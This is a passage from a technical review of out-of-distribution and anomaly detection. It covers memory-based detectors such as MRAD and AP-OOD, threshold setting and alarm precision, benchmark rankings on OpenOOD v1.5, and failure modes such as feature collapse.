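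Factories usually have many photographs of flawless products and few of defects. A defect may cover a small part of the picture, so a feature vector for the whole image can miss it. PatchCore (Roth et al., 2022) therefore uses a network pretrained on ordinary photographs to compute feature vectors for small patches of flawless images. It stores a selection of these vectors that covers the variety of patches, then compares each patch of a new image with its nearest stored patch. A large distance marks a possible defect, and the score of the whole image depends mostly on its most unusual patch.

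PatchCore needs flawless images of the product it inspects. *MRAD* (Xu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) is designed for cases where no such images are available. Its memory holds labeled examples of other products, both flawless and defective. The assumption is that a scratch or crack changes an image's features in a similar way on any product.

MRAD takes its features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, and stores them at two levels. The image-level memory has one vector per image, labelled flawless or defective. The patch-level memory has vectors averaged over regions. A defective image has two of these, one from inside the marked defect and one from outside it, and a flawless image has one. A memory built from VisA, a dataset of 12 kinds of product, contains 2,162 image vectors and 3,093 region vectors.

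A new image attends to all the stored vectors, and its score is the share of attention weight on defective examples:

a(q) = Σ_{i defective} w_i

This is label agreement with the labels "flawless" and "defective", much like the ratio of ID examples to outliers in Hopfield Boosting. Repeating the calculation for each patch gives a map of likely defects. The final score is the image-level share plus the average of the highest 1% of values in the map.

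The simplest version, MRAD-TF, involves no training. It uses β = 1 and vectors of length 1, so the weights are nearly equal. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to all 1,200 defective VisA images and 0.8 to all 962 flawless ones scores 0.58. Swapping the two similarities lowers the score to 0.53. Such small differences can still rank images correctly, but at this β the score mostly compares average similarity to the two groups, so a close match to one defect hardly changes it.

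A second version, MRAD-FT, learns two linear maps at each level, one for the queries and one for the stored keys, while CLIP stays fixed. Because the training images are also in the memory, each would match itself perfectly, so training ignores the most similar 5% of entries at the image level and 20% at the patch level. Training needs only one pass through the data. A third version, MRAD-CLIP, uses the resulting defect map to adjust learned text descriptions of a "good object" and a "damaged object", then compares each patch with both.

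Xu and colleagues tested the three versions on 16 industrial and medical datasets. They used VisA as the memory except when testing on VisA itself. The other methods in the table also use CLIP but compare images with text descriptions.

| Method | Training | AUROC for images | AUROC for pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP | None | 75.1% | 73.0% | 840 ms |
| MRAD-TF | None | 81.0% | 85.5% | 198 ms |
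| FAPrompt | Yes | 91.3% | 90.7% | 233 ms |
| MRAD-FT | Yes | 92.0% | 91.9% | 199 ms |
| MRAD-CLIP | Yes | 92.7% | 92.7% | 203 ms |

Learning the linear maps raised the image AUROC by 11 points, much more than MRAD-FT's 0.7-point lead over FAPrompt, so the features need adjusting before retrieval works well. MRAD-TF's lead over WinCLIP does not hold on every benchmark. On MVTec-AD, a common benchmark of industrial products, WinCLIP had an image AUROC of 91.8% and MRAD-TF had 79.0%.

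The trained versions need few stored examples. Reducing the patch-level memory to 100 random entries lowered their pixel AUROC on MVTec-AD by only a few tenths of a point. This fits Xu and colleagues' explanation that defects on different products shift CLIP's features in a common direction, since a hundred examples may be enough to establish that direction. But as in Hopfield Boosting, the score can miss an input that resembles neither group, such as a defect that changes the features in some other way.

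### Text: attention over the tokens of one input

Text raises a similar problem to small defects, because a language model produces a feature vector for every token. Detectors usually average these vectors and apply Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours to the result. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging can hide an anomaly.

Suppose every ID text has two tokens, with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an OOD text has two tokens with features (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both texts average to (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can distinguish them, even though neither OOD token resembles an ID token.

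AP-OOD replaces the average with attention. Its query is a learned vector u, and the keys and values are the tokens of the input. With u = (1, 1) and β = 1, the similarity scores of the ID tokens are 2 and −2, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02 and the weighted sum is about (0.96, 0.96). Both OOD tokens have a score of 0, so they get equal weights and their sum is still (0, 0), which makes the two texts easy to separate.

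This attention runs over the tokens of one input and not over stored examples. AP-OOD does compare the input with its training data, but only through a summary. After training, it pools the tokens of all training texts with the same query, once, and keeps the resulting vector μ. With several learned queries u_j, the distance of an input is

d² = Σ_j (u_j·z_j − u_j·μ_j)²

where z_j is the weighted sum of the input's own tokens for query u_j. Training makes this distance small for ID texts. A second term in the loss rewards long query vectors, since otherwise setting them all to zero would make every distance zero. At β = 0, every token has the same weight, and with as many queries as feature dimensions, d² becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance between averages.

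Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarises BBC news articles and on one that translates English into French. Such models can fail badly on unfamiliar text. The researchers cite earlier work in which a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". The OOD texts for the summariser included news from other publishers, forum posts and chat dialogues. The table gives the average FPR95 without auxiliary outliers, using features of either the model's input or its output.

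| Task and features | AP-OOD | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, input | 4.7% | 60.6% | 39.7% |
| Summaries, output | 16.3% | 39.0% | 41.5% |
| Translation, input | 75.3% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| Translation, output | 70.4% | 81.1% | 84.3% |

On summarization with input features, AP-OOD accepted only 13% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, while nearest neighbours accepted 99%. These articles are the same kind of text as the training data. On translation, AP-OOD was better on average but still accepted most OOD texts, so it would be of limited use.

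The nearest-neighbour detector stored averaged vectors, which had already lost the information that AP-OOD uses, so these results are not evidence against storing examples of text. Storing vectors pooled by learned attention would be a fairer test.

AP-OOD also works beyond text. In a test on recordings of industrial machines, a transformer had learned to recognise seven machines, and eight others served as OOD. AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 22.4%, compared with 36.4% for softmax confidence. AP-OOD can also train on auxiliary outliers by increasing the distance it assigns to them. On the summarisation task, its AUROC rose as Hofmann and colleagues added more of these outliers, up to 10,000.

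## Setting the threshold and comparing with other methods

A detector's score ranks inputs by familiarity, but a deployed system also needs a threshold to decide which ones to flag. The threshold determines how many false alarms people must handle, and the fraction of alarms that are correct depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Choosing between detectors is harder, because the same scoring method can rank first on one benchmark and last on another.

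### Setting the threshold on held-out data

Choosing the threshold requires ID examples that were not used in training and are not stored in the memory, because a stored example would match itself perfectly. To accept 95% of ID inputs, the threshold should be just above the lowest 5% of these held-out examples' scores. With 1,000 examples, it is the 51st lowest score.

The true acceptance rate will differ a little from 95% because the held-out examples are a random sample. With 1,000 examples, the rate's standard deviation is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. With 100 examples it is about 2.2 points, so the system could easily flag 3% or 7% of in-distribution inputs instead of 5%.

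The held-out examples also have to resemble what the system will receive. *OpenOOD v1.5* expanded the ImageNet test set with corrupted photographs, images in other styles and newly collected photographs, all showing the known classes. Near-OOD AUROC then fell by more than 10% for most detectors. It fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for softmax confidence and from 73.8% to 61.2% for SHE, the Hopfield score that stores one mean per class. A threshold set on clean photographs would probably flag many blurred or stylised images of known classes. Adding such images to the held-out set reduces these false alarms, but it also lowers the threshold and lets more OOD inputs through.

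### How many alarms are right

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. Its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and 29% of OOD inputs. This FPR95 of 29% is about the average for Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector on CIFAR-10.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 71 | 29 | 100 |
| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All inputs | 566 | 9,434 | 10,000 |

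Only 71 of the 566 alarms, or one in eight, are correct. A better score would help little, because even a detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would raise 495 false alarms at this threshold, and only one alarm in six would be correct.

Moving the threshold has a larger effect. A threshold that accepts 99% of ID inputs produces only 99 false alarms. If the detector still catches 50 of the OOD inputs, about one alarm in three is correct, but the detector misses the other 50 OOD inputs. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 shows how many it would catch at that setting, so a designer should measure detection at the threshold the system will use.

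In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD, and the detector flags a share d of OOD inputs and a share α of ID inputs, the share of alarms that are right is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)α]

With the same detector and threshold, raising π, the fraction of inputs that are OOD, from 1% to 10% raises the share of alarms that are truly OOD from 13% to 61%. Many benchmarks contain about as many OOD images as ID images, or more, so alarms look far more reliable there than they would be in use.

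The same effect appears in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested detectors on digital microscope slides of tissue, with two kinds of lung cancer as ID. The nearest-neighbour detector had almost the same AUROC for breast cancer (79.2%) and pancreatic cancer (78.1%). But the area under its precision–recall curve, which reflects the share of alarms that are right, was 73.8% for breast cancer and only 39.5% for pancreatic cancer, probably mainly because there were 859 breast cancer slides and only 209 pancreatic cancer slides.

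### A test protocol

A fair comparison between detectors takes six steps:

1. Hold out ID examples for setting the threshold, apart from the memory and the final test set.
2. Tune settings such as k and β on one group of outliers, and test on another group with different classes.
3. Report near OOD and far OOD results separately.
4. Compute every score from the same trained network.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
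6. Report the classifier's accuracy and the detector's running time.

For CIFAR-10, *OpenOOD v1.5* holds out 1,000 of the 10,000 ID test images and tunes detectors on 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that do not appear in the final test. Many earlier papers tuned their methods on the test outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training and test outliers shared classes, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

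The newer benchmark still takes some of its tuning and test images from the same dataset, which may favour detectors with many settings to tune. Hofmann and colleagues were stricter when tuning Hopfield Boosting, their method that trains with a memory of outliers. They used handwritten digits, random noise and differently prepared ImageNet images, none of which appear in the final test.

Near and far OOD need separate results because a method can improve detection of one and not the other. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies existing scores by a factor that depends on the strength of the network's activations. On six far-OOD datasets for CIFAR-10, this lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 35.5% to 16.6%. On CIFAR-100, which is near OOD for CIFAR-10, the method was only marginally better than SCALE, an existing method.

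Repeated training shows which differences are larger than chance. Over three runs in *OpenOOD v1.5*, near OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.2 points for nearest neighbours and 2.4 for Mahalanobis distance. A single bad run can also cause the variation. When Hofmann and colleagues trained Hopfield Boosting five times with a DenseNet, the best run accepted 0.24% of house numbers and the worst accepted 5.59%.

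Classification accuracy matters because a training method can improve detection while making the classifier less accurate. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the contrastive method CSI had a near-OOD AUROC of 89.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.0% for softmax confidence on an ordinary network, but it lowered classification accuracy from 95.1% to 91.2%.

Running times depend on the software as well as the method. In the benchmark, nearest-neighbour search is among the methods that can take orders of magnitude longer than softmax confidence on batches of 200 ImageNet images. In Sun and colleagues' tests, detection with a full search took only about 50% longer than with the energy score, so an efficient search program can remove most of the difference.

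### Rankings on OpenOOD v1.5

The benchmark covers about 40 methods, including ASH and relative Mahalanobis distance. ASH, an activation-shaping method, removes most of the activations in a late layer, simplifies the rest and then computes the energy as usual. Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects the ordinary Mahalanobis distance by also measuring how far an input is from the training set as a whole.

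The table gives near and far OOD AUROC with ResNet-18. The figures come from the benchmark's paper and from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), which lists the benchmark's results beside its own.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-200 near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 |
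| Energy of the logits | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 |
| SHE | 81.5 / 85.3 | 79.0 / 76.9 | 80.2 / 89.8 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 |

The nearest-neighbour method did best of these seven on CIFAR-10 and came a close second for far OOD on the other two datasets. For near OOD, its advantage disappeared as the number of classes grew, and on ImageNet-200 it scored below softmax confidence. With 200 classes, an unfamiliar class more often lies close to some known class, so distance alone may no longer separate them.

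SHE scored below softmax confidence in every column. This is only weak evidence against Hopfield scores in general, because the benchmark did not test a score that sums similarity over individual examples. Mahalanobis distance did worst on the two datasets with more classes. Its poor results may be partly due to unscaled features, which Müller and Hein found to reduce its performance.

Training methods can matter more than the choice of score. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm, which trains without outliers, reached an AUROC of 92.3% for near OOD and 96.7% for far OOD. But on the full ImageNet, the best results came from applying a score to a network trained in the usual way, and changing the training images improved them further. AugMix, which blends each training image with altered copies, raised ASH's near OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%.

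### Why the ranking changes with the encoder

Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested their own method, BBAS, which uses boxes instead of distances to stored examples. It groups the training examples of each class into clusters and records the smallest and largest value of every feature in each cluster, which form a box. An input's score is the number of features that fall outside the best-fitting box. A second version averages this count over all classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities.

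The next table compares scores on the full ImageNet with a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). BBAS is the averaged version.

| Score | ResNet-50 near / far | ViT-B/16 near / far | Swin-T near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0 / 85.2 | 73.5 / 86.0 | 76.8 / 86.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 / 74.3 | 79.0 / 92.6 | 75.2 / 91.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 / 90.2 | 74.1 / 90.8 | 71.6 / 89.4 |
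| SHE | 73.8 / 90.9 | 76.1 / 92.4 | 76.6 / 89.8 |
| ASH | 78.2 / 95.7 | 53.2 / 51.6 | 46.5 / 44.6 |
| BBAS | 78.6 / 95.1 | 82.3 / 92.0 | 83.0 / 93.0 |

ASH had the best far OOD result with ResNet-50 but performed close to chance with the transformers. Mahalanobis distance went from worst with ResNet-50 to among the best with the transformers. The nearest neighbours method's results changed little, and SHE scored higher than nearest neighbours in all six columns, unlike on CIFAR-10.

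*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reran many of these scores on a larger transformer, Swin-B, using five far OOD datasets. ASH's AUROC was 16.5%, so it usually scored OOD images as more familiar than ID images. *OpenOOD v1.5* suggests that most scores of this kind suit convolutional networks because their designers developed them on such networks. For example, ResNet features are never negative but transformer features can be, so removing and rescaling activations may have quite different effects.

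The two standard metrics also gave different rankings on Swin-B. Nearest neighbours did better than softmax confidence on AUROC (87.0% against 81.8%) but worse on FPR95 (69.1% against 61.3%). Changing the features made a larger difference than choosing between these scores. Networks of this kind usually average each feature over the whole image, which hides how much it varied from place to place. When Hassan and colleagues added a multiple of each feature's standard deviation to its average, the FPR95 of nearest neighbours fell to 37.2%.

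Features from different layers help detect different kinds of OOD images. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added features from three convolutional layers to the penultimate-layer features, BBAS's far OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 83.5% to 90.0%, but its near OOD AUROC fell from 79.6% to 77.1%. Earlier layers pick up colours and textures, which distinguish digits from photographs but not one kind of photographed object from another.

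The same experiment shows why step 4 of the protocol should cover the features as well as the network. On CIFAR-10, the published BBAS result for far OOD is 94.5%, against 93.0% for nearest neighbours. When BBAS used only penultimate features, as the nearest-neighbour detector does, it reached 92.5%, so its advantage on this test comes from the additional layers rather than the boxes.

### Pathology slides

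Kahya and colleagues compared 40 existing detectors with ZIO, their own method. They extracted each slide's features with TITAN, a network pretrained on pathology images and text. ZIO builds one vector per ID class by averaging the features of a single example slide with those of a text description. An input's score is its highest cosine similarity to any of these vectors.

The table averages the AUROC over five datasets of breast, colon, pancreatic and brain cancers.

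| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| SCALE (activation shaping) | 74.0% |
| Energy of the logits | 78.4% |
| Softmax confidence | 79.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.9% |
| Similarity to one example slide per class | 95.2% |
| ZIO | 97.4% |

Surprisingly, one example slide per class did much better than a nearest-neighbour search, but the comparison is not entirely even. ZIO and the single-slide score use TITAN's features directly, while the existing detectors use a ResNet-18 that the researchers trained on those features to distinguish the two lung cancers. Training for that task does little to make a network preserve the information that distinguishes a lung from a colon.

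Mahalanobis distance still did well with this extra network, so the network must keep some of the relevant information. Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which ID features hardly vary, and a cancer from another organ may differ mainly in those directions. Plain distance depends mostly on the directions with the most variation, which here probably separate the two lung cancers. Running the nearest-neighbour search on TITAN's own features would show how much of the search's deficit comes from the extra network.

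The single-slide score also depends on which slide it uses. Across 30 randomly chosen slides, its AUROC on these datasets had a standard deviation of 3 to 7 points.

### The same score in different papers

Which score is better can differ between papers, even when they use the same ID dataset and network design. The table gives the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Source | OOD datasets | Softmax | Energy | ASH | SHE |
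|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassan and colleagues, *Catalyst* | Six | 91.3% | 94.2% | 96.0% | not tested |
| Hofmann and colleagues | The same six | 91.6% | 92.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| *OpenOOD v1.5*, far OOD | Four | 90.7% | 91.2% | 78.5% | 85.3% |

The results for softmax confidence are within one point of each other, while those for ASH range from 96.0% to 78.5%. ASH is the best of three scores in the first row and the worst of four in the others. The OOD datasets explain only part of this variation, since the first two rows use the same ones. Hofmann and colleagues and the OpenOOD team also trained their networks with nearly identical settings. The remaining possible causes are ASH's settings, image preparation and chance differences between trained networks, and none of the papers separates their effects.

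SHE's results also differ between experiments. Its average FPR95 was 31.7% in Hofmann and colleagues' experiment and 7.4% in Moriai and colleagues' experiment, which used the same network design. Hofmann and colleagues used features from two layers and ignored the predicted class. They suspect that their results were worse than those in the original SHE paper mainly because that paper's networks were trained on more heavily altered images.

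Papers also define FPR95 in two ways. Hofmann and colleagues follow the usual definition, in which the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. *OpenOOD v1.5* treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its threshold flags 95% of OOD inputs and its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs it also flags.

In the earlier example, with ID scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and OOD scores of 0.6 and 0.3, the usual FPR95 is 50%. Under the other definition, the threshold has to be above 0.6 to catch both OOD inputs, which flags one of the three ID inputs and gives an FPR95 of 33%. AUROC is the same under both definitions. The three sources in the table report nearly the same AUROC for softmax confidence, but their FPR95 values are 58.3%, 49.2% and 31.7%. Wan and colleagues' FPR95 values for softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 match OpenOOD's, so their comparison with outlier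 exposure probably uses OpenOOD's definition too.

Copying results instead of rerunning the methods can also introduce errors. Yahiaoui and colleagues list a far OOD AUROC of 74.25% on ImageNet for an ensemble version of Mahalanobis distance, the same as for the single version, but the original figure for the ensemble in *OpenOOD v1.5* is 67.52%.

Comparisons are least reliable when the methods use different networks. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.85 with Hein and colleagues' network and 0.925 with Hofmann and colleagues' ResNet-18. On the same two datasets, ProtoAttend's AUROC was 0.838 and that of Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector was 0.955. Changing the network can account for more than half of a gap this size, so these results do not clearly show that plain distance works better than learned attention. ProtoAttend's score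 may also not measure label agreement, because Arık and Pfister's description of it is ambiguous.

### Flaws in the test images

Some OOD datasets are easy because a detector can recognise image artefacts instead of unfamiliar content. LSUN-Resize contains scenes that its creators shrank to the size of CIFAR images, which left visible artefacts. *OpenOOD v1.5* excludes it for this reason. Hofmann and colleagues suspect that iSUN has the same problem, because it gave very similar results to LSUN-Resize.

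LSUN-Resize and iSUN seem to favour detectors trained with outliers. In Hofmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the energy score accepted 31% of LSUN-Resize images and 35% of iSUN images, while nearly every method trained with outliers accepted none from either dataset. The training outliers were also shrunken photographs, taken from ImageNet, so the networks may have learned to recognise signs of shrinking. Without the two datasets, the average FPR95 rises from 0.92% to 1.37% for Hopfield Boosting and from 2.28% to 3.42% for POEM, another method trained with outliers, but only from 34.1% to 34.7% for the energy score.

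Places365 has the opposite problem, because some of its supposedly OOD images show known classes. Hofmann and colleagues looked at the 100 Places365 images that Hopfield Boosting rated most familiar and found many that showed CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, horses, cars, dogs and trucks. Accepting these images is correct, but the benchmark counts it as an error. If 4% of a dataset's images show known classes and a detector accepts 95% of those, its FPR95 can't fall below 3.8%. Hopfield Boosting's FPR95 on Places365 was 4.3%, so mislabelled images could account for much of it. OpenOOD v1.5 removes 1,305 such images from Places365 and 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet.

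A dataset can also be biased against one score. ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because they fool the softmax confidence of a ResNet-50, so softmax confidence looks worse on it than on an ordinary collection. Hassan and colleagues use ImageNet-O as one of three near OOD datasets in *DAVIS*.

### Learned attention against plain distance

No published experiment seems to compare learned attention over training examples with plain distance on the same encoder. None of the methods in *OpenOOD v1.5* or the 40 that Kahya and colleagues tested scores inputs by such attention.

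The closest evidence comes from other tasks. In Thimonier and colleagues' anomaly detector for tabular data, retrieval by learned squared-distance attention did slightly better than retrieval by nearest neighbours, but the final score was a reconstruction error in both cases. In MRAD, learned linear maps greatly improved the detection of product defects while the encoder stayed fixed. However, MRAD scored images by the labels of the retrieved examples both with and without the maps, so this test shows that learning the comparison helps, but not whether attention weights are better than distances.

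A direct test would take fairly little compute. ProtoAttend produces a feature vector, a query and attention weights for every input, so researchers could calculate label agreement, the largest weight, total similarity and the distance to the k-th neighbour from a single trained model. They could compare all four scores on OpenOOD's near and far datasets over several training runs. Comparing the model with an ordinary classifier that uses the same encoder would show whether training with a memory had changed the features. Running the nearest-neighbour search once on the encoder's features and once on the learned queries and keys would separate the effect of learning the comparison from the effect of the softmax.

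## How these detectors fail and how failure shows

People review the inputs that a detector flags, so they notice false alarms quickly. An unfamiliar input that the detector accepts goes to the classifier, and people may never review it. These missed inputs are the most serious failures and the hardest to notice, so finding them usually takes a deliberate check.

### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when the encoder gives an unfamiliar input almost the same features as a known class. No score computed from the stored training examples can then detect that the input is unfamiliar.

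In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as OOD inputs. The network classified the three known classes with 95% accuracy, but nothing in its task required it to learn how dogs differ from cats. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

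An operator of such a system would see it accept dogs as cats, with high similarity scores and retrieved examples that all have the same label. Looking at those examples helps reveal the error, since a person will notice that the closest matches for a dog are all cats.

If the operator has some examples of the missed inputs, another check is to train a linear classifier to separate their features from ID features, then test it on further examples. If the classifier fails, the encoder has probably lost the difference, and a new score is unlikely to help. If it succeeds, the features contain the difference, but the detector's score doesn't use it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* reports the second outcome in all 19 of its properly constructed tests. A classifier trained on OOD examples had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted to ID data alone matched the classifier.

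Collapse is especially likely when the training images are all of one kind, such as microscope slides or satellite pictures. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, explain that training tends to discard what all the images have in common because it doesn't help tell their classes apart. But that common appearance is what distinguishes a microscope slide from a street scene. A ResNet-50 trained on six kinds of colon tissue, for example, produced 2,048 features that effectively varied in only about five independent directions.

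Contrastive training greatly improved distance-based detection on CIFAR-10 but did not solve this problem. Yang and colleagues tested it on eight such datasets, using images from other domains as OOD. Contrastive training raised FPR95, which by OpenOOD's definition counts ID inputs flagged as OOD, from 35.0% to 44.4% for nearest neighbours and from 25.6% to 32.0% for Mahalanobis distance.

### Encoders that preserve distances

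One remedy is to force the encoder h to keep different inputs apart. For any two inputs x and x′, and some positive constants L₁ and L₂, it should satisfy

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the input from moving the features far. Liu, Lin and colleagues built this condition into SNGP, a classifier designed to become less certain as inputs move away from the training data (*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, 2020).

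Residual networks can meet the condition because each block outputs its own input plus a correction, x + g(x). Suppose the corrections for two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between those inputs, with α below 1. The corrections can then cancel at most a fraction α of that distance, leaving at least 1 − α of it. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) gives the result for a whole network of B blocks, which changes the distance by a factor between (1 − α)^B and (1 + α)^B. Spectral normalisation, which Mukhoti and colleagues also used, keeps α small by limiting the weights of each layer.

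The guarantee is weak for deep networks. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the factor lies between 0.001 and 58, so a distance could shrink a thousandfold. Practical settings are even looser. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues set the limit for each layer to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The lower bound requires α below 1, so it does not apply at that setting. They also note that the steps where a network reduces an image's resolution do not satisfy the condition.

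DUE, the paper's own method, combines a constrained encoder with a Gaussian process. In this experiment, the Gaussian process bases its predictions on an input's similarity to ten learned reference points. The table compares DUE with other methods, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and images of house numbers as the out-of-distribution data.

| Method | Relative running time | Accuracy | AUROC |
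|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1× | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| DUQ | 3.5× | 94.9% | 0.940 |
| SNGP | 1× | 96.0% | 0.940 |
| DUE | 1× | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Five ordinary networks combined | 5× | 96.6% | 0.967 |

DUE adds little time and lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point. It is less clear how much of its advantage comes from preserving distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested two older Gaussian-process methods, whose AUROCs rose from 0.498 and 0.876 to about 0.96 with the constrained encoder. But the unconstrained encoder was VGG-19, an older design without residual connections, so the two encoders differed in architecture as well as in the constraint.

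Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, varied the strength of the constraint and found that it did not correlate strongly with OOD detection performance. They suspect that the distance between two images is the wrong thing to preserve. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change more pixel values than replacing a small object in it. Liu, Lin and colleagues had argued that the condition usually preserves differences in meaning, because the upper bound makes the encoder less sensitive to meaningless changes in pixels.

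Familiar features also don't guarantee a correct prediction. Postels and colleagues tested how well uncertainty scores separate correct predictions from wrong ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Mukhoti and colleagues' density score had an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.782 for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network.

### Large pretrained encoders

An encoder pretrained on varied images has learned many distinctions that training a small classifier does not require. Yang and colleagues tested how much these distinctions help with specialised images. The table gives FPR95, defined as before, for Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the eight datasets.

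| Encoder | Images from other domains | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50 trained with guidance from DINOv2 | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2, unchanged | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the dataset | 22.3% | 68.3% |

Without fine-tuning, DINOv2 detected images from other domains almost perfectly but did worst on new classes from the same domain. Fine-tuning improved its detection of new classes, but it lost most of its advantage on other domains because training on the narrow dataset brought back the collapse.

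The guided ResNet-50 is a compromise that needs DINOv2 during training but not afterwards. Yang and colleagues removed the directions that separate the known classes from DINOv2's features, then trained the ResNet-50 both to classify images and to predict what remained of those features. When set to catch 95% of images from new classes in the same domain, it still flagged 59% of familiar images.

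Unchanged DINOv2 features did much better in Mannix and Bondell's near OOD test on CIFAR-10. The new classes in that test were everyday things, which DINOv2 has probably learned to tell apart, whereas it may have learned little about kinds of kidney tissue. A designer should therefore hold out a few classes from the intended application and test the encoder on those.

### Do the scores measure the right thing?

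Li and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond particular encoders. Distance-based scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and scores based on class probabilities measure whether its class is unclear. Neither gives the probability that the input came from a different distribution. A cat in a strange pose has unusual features, and a photograph of several known objects has an unclear class, but both are in-distribution. When Li and colleagues tried to separate ImageNet photographs of several known objects from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from other classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

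A better estimate of the ID density does not solve this. In one of their examples, ID inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs come from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The exact ID density is the same at −2 and 2, although −2 is far more likely to be ID. Ranking by density gives an AUROC of about 86%. Treating larger numbers as less familiar gives 92%, but choosing that rule requires knowing on which side the OOD inputs lie. Total similarity has the same limit because it is an estimate of density.

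Information about OOD inputs can also improve detection for images. When Li and colleagues used OOD examples to select the most informative directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on four ImageNet networks rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, in a vision transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made textures and nature photographs harder to detect.

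Training the classifier with an extra "none of these" class has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

One reply to this argument disputes its claim that some errors are irreducible. Li and colleagues estimate these errors with a linear classifier, the same check described for feature collapse, and conclude that no feature-based method could avoid them. But if ID features lie near 0 and OOD features lie near −1 and 1, no single dividing point separates the two groups, while distance from the ID examples separates them perfectly. The linear classifier's error therefore isn't a lower limit for every detector.

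Another reply is that the two questions often have the same answer. Sun and colleagues' theorem assumes that OOD features are spread evenly. That assumption is too simple, but the features of far OOD inputs are often spread evenly enough for distance-based detection to work.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* adds that some apparent failures come from badly constructed tests, which researchers can correct. It presents this as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument.

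Whether a detector has failed also depends on how OOD is defined. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Based on its uncertainty scores, the model accepted more than 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a different dataset with the same three labels. This is a failure if the aim is to detect a new source, but it is correct under *OpenOOD v1.5*'s rule, which counts known classes in a changed style as ID. Li and colleagues say that users often want a model to cope with mild changes of this kind instead of flagging them.

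None of these fixes helps detect the dogs to which the encoder gave the features of cats. Detecting them would require a different encoder or examples of what the existing one misses.

### Contaminated, mislabelled and missing entries

If OOD examples get into the memory, the detector matches similar inputs to them and accepts those inputs. Typically, one kind of unfamiliar input keeps passing while the detector still catches others. In the contaminated document benchmark from *Decodable but Not Detectable*, properly holding out the unknown class raised the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC from 0.634 to 0.924.

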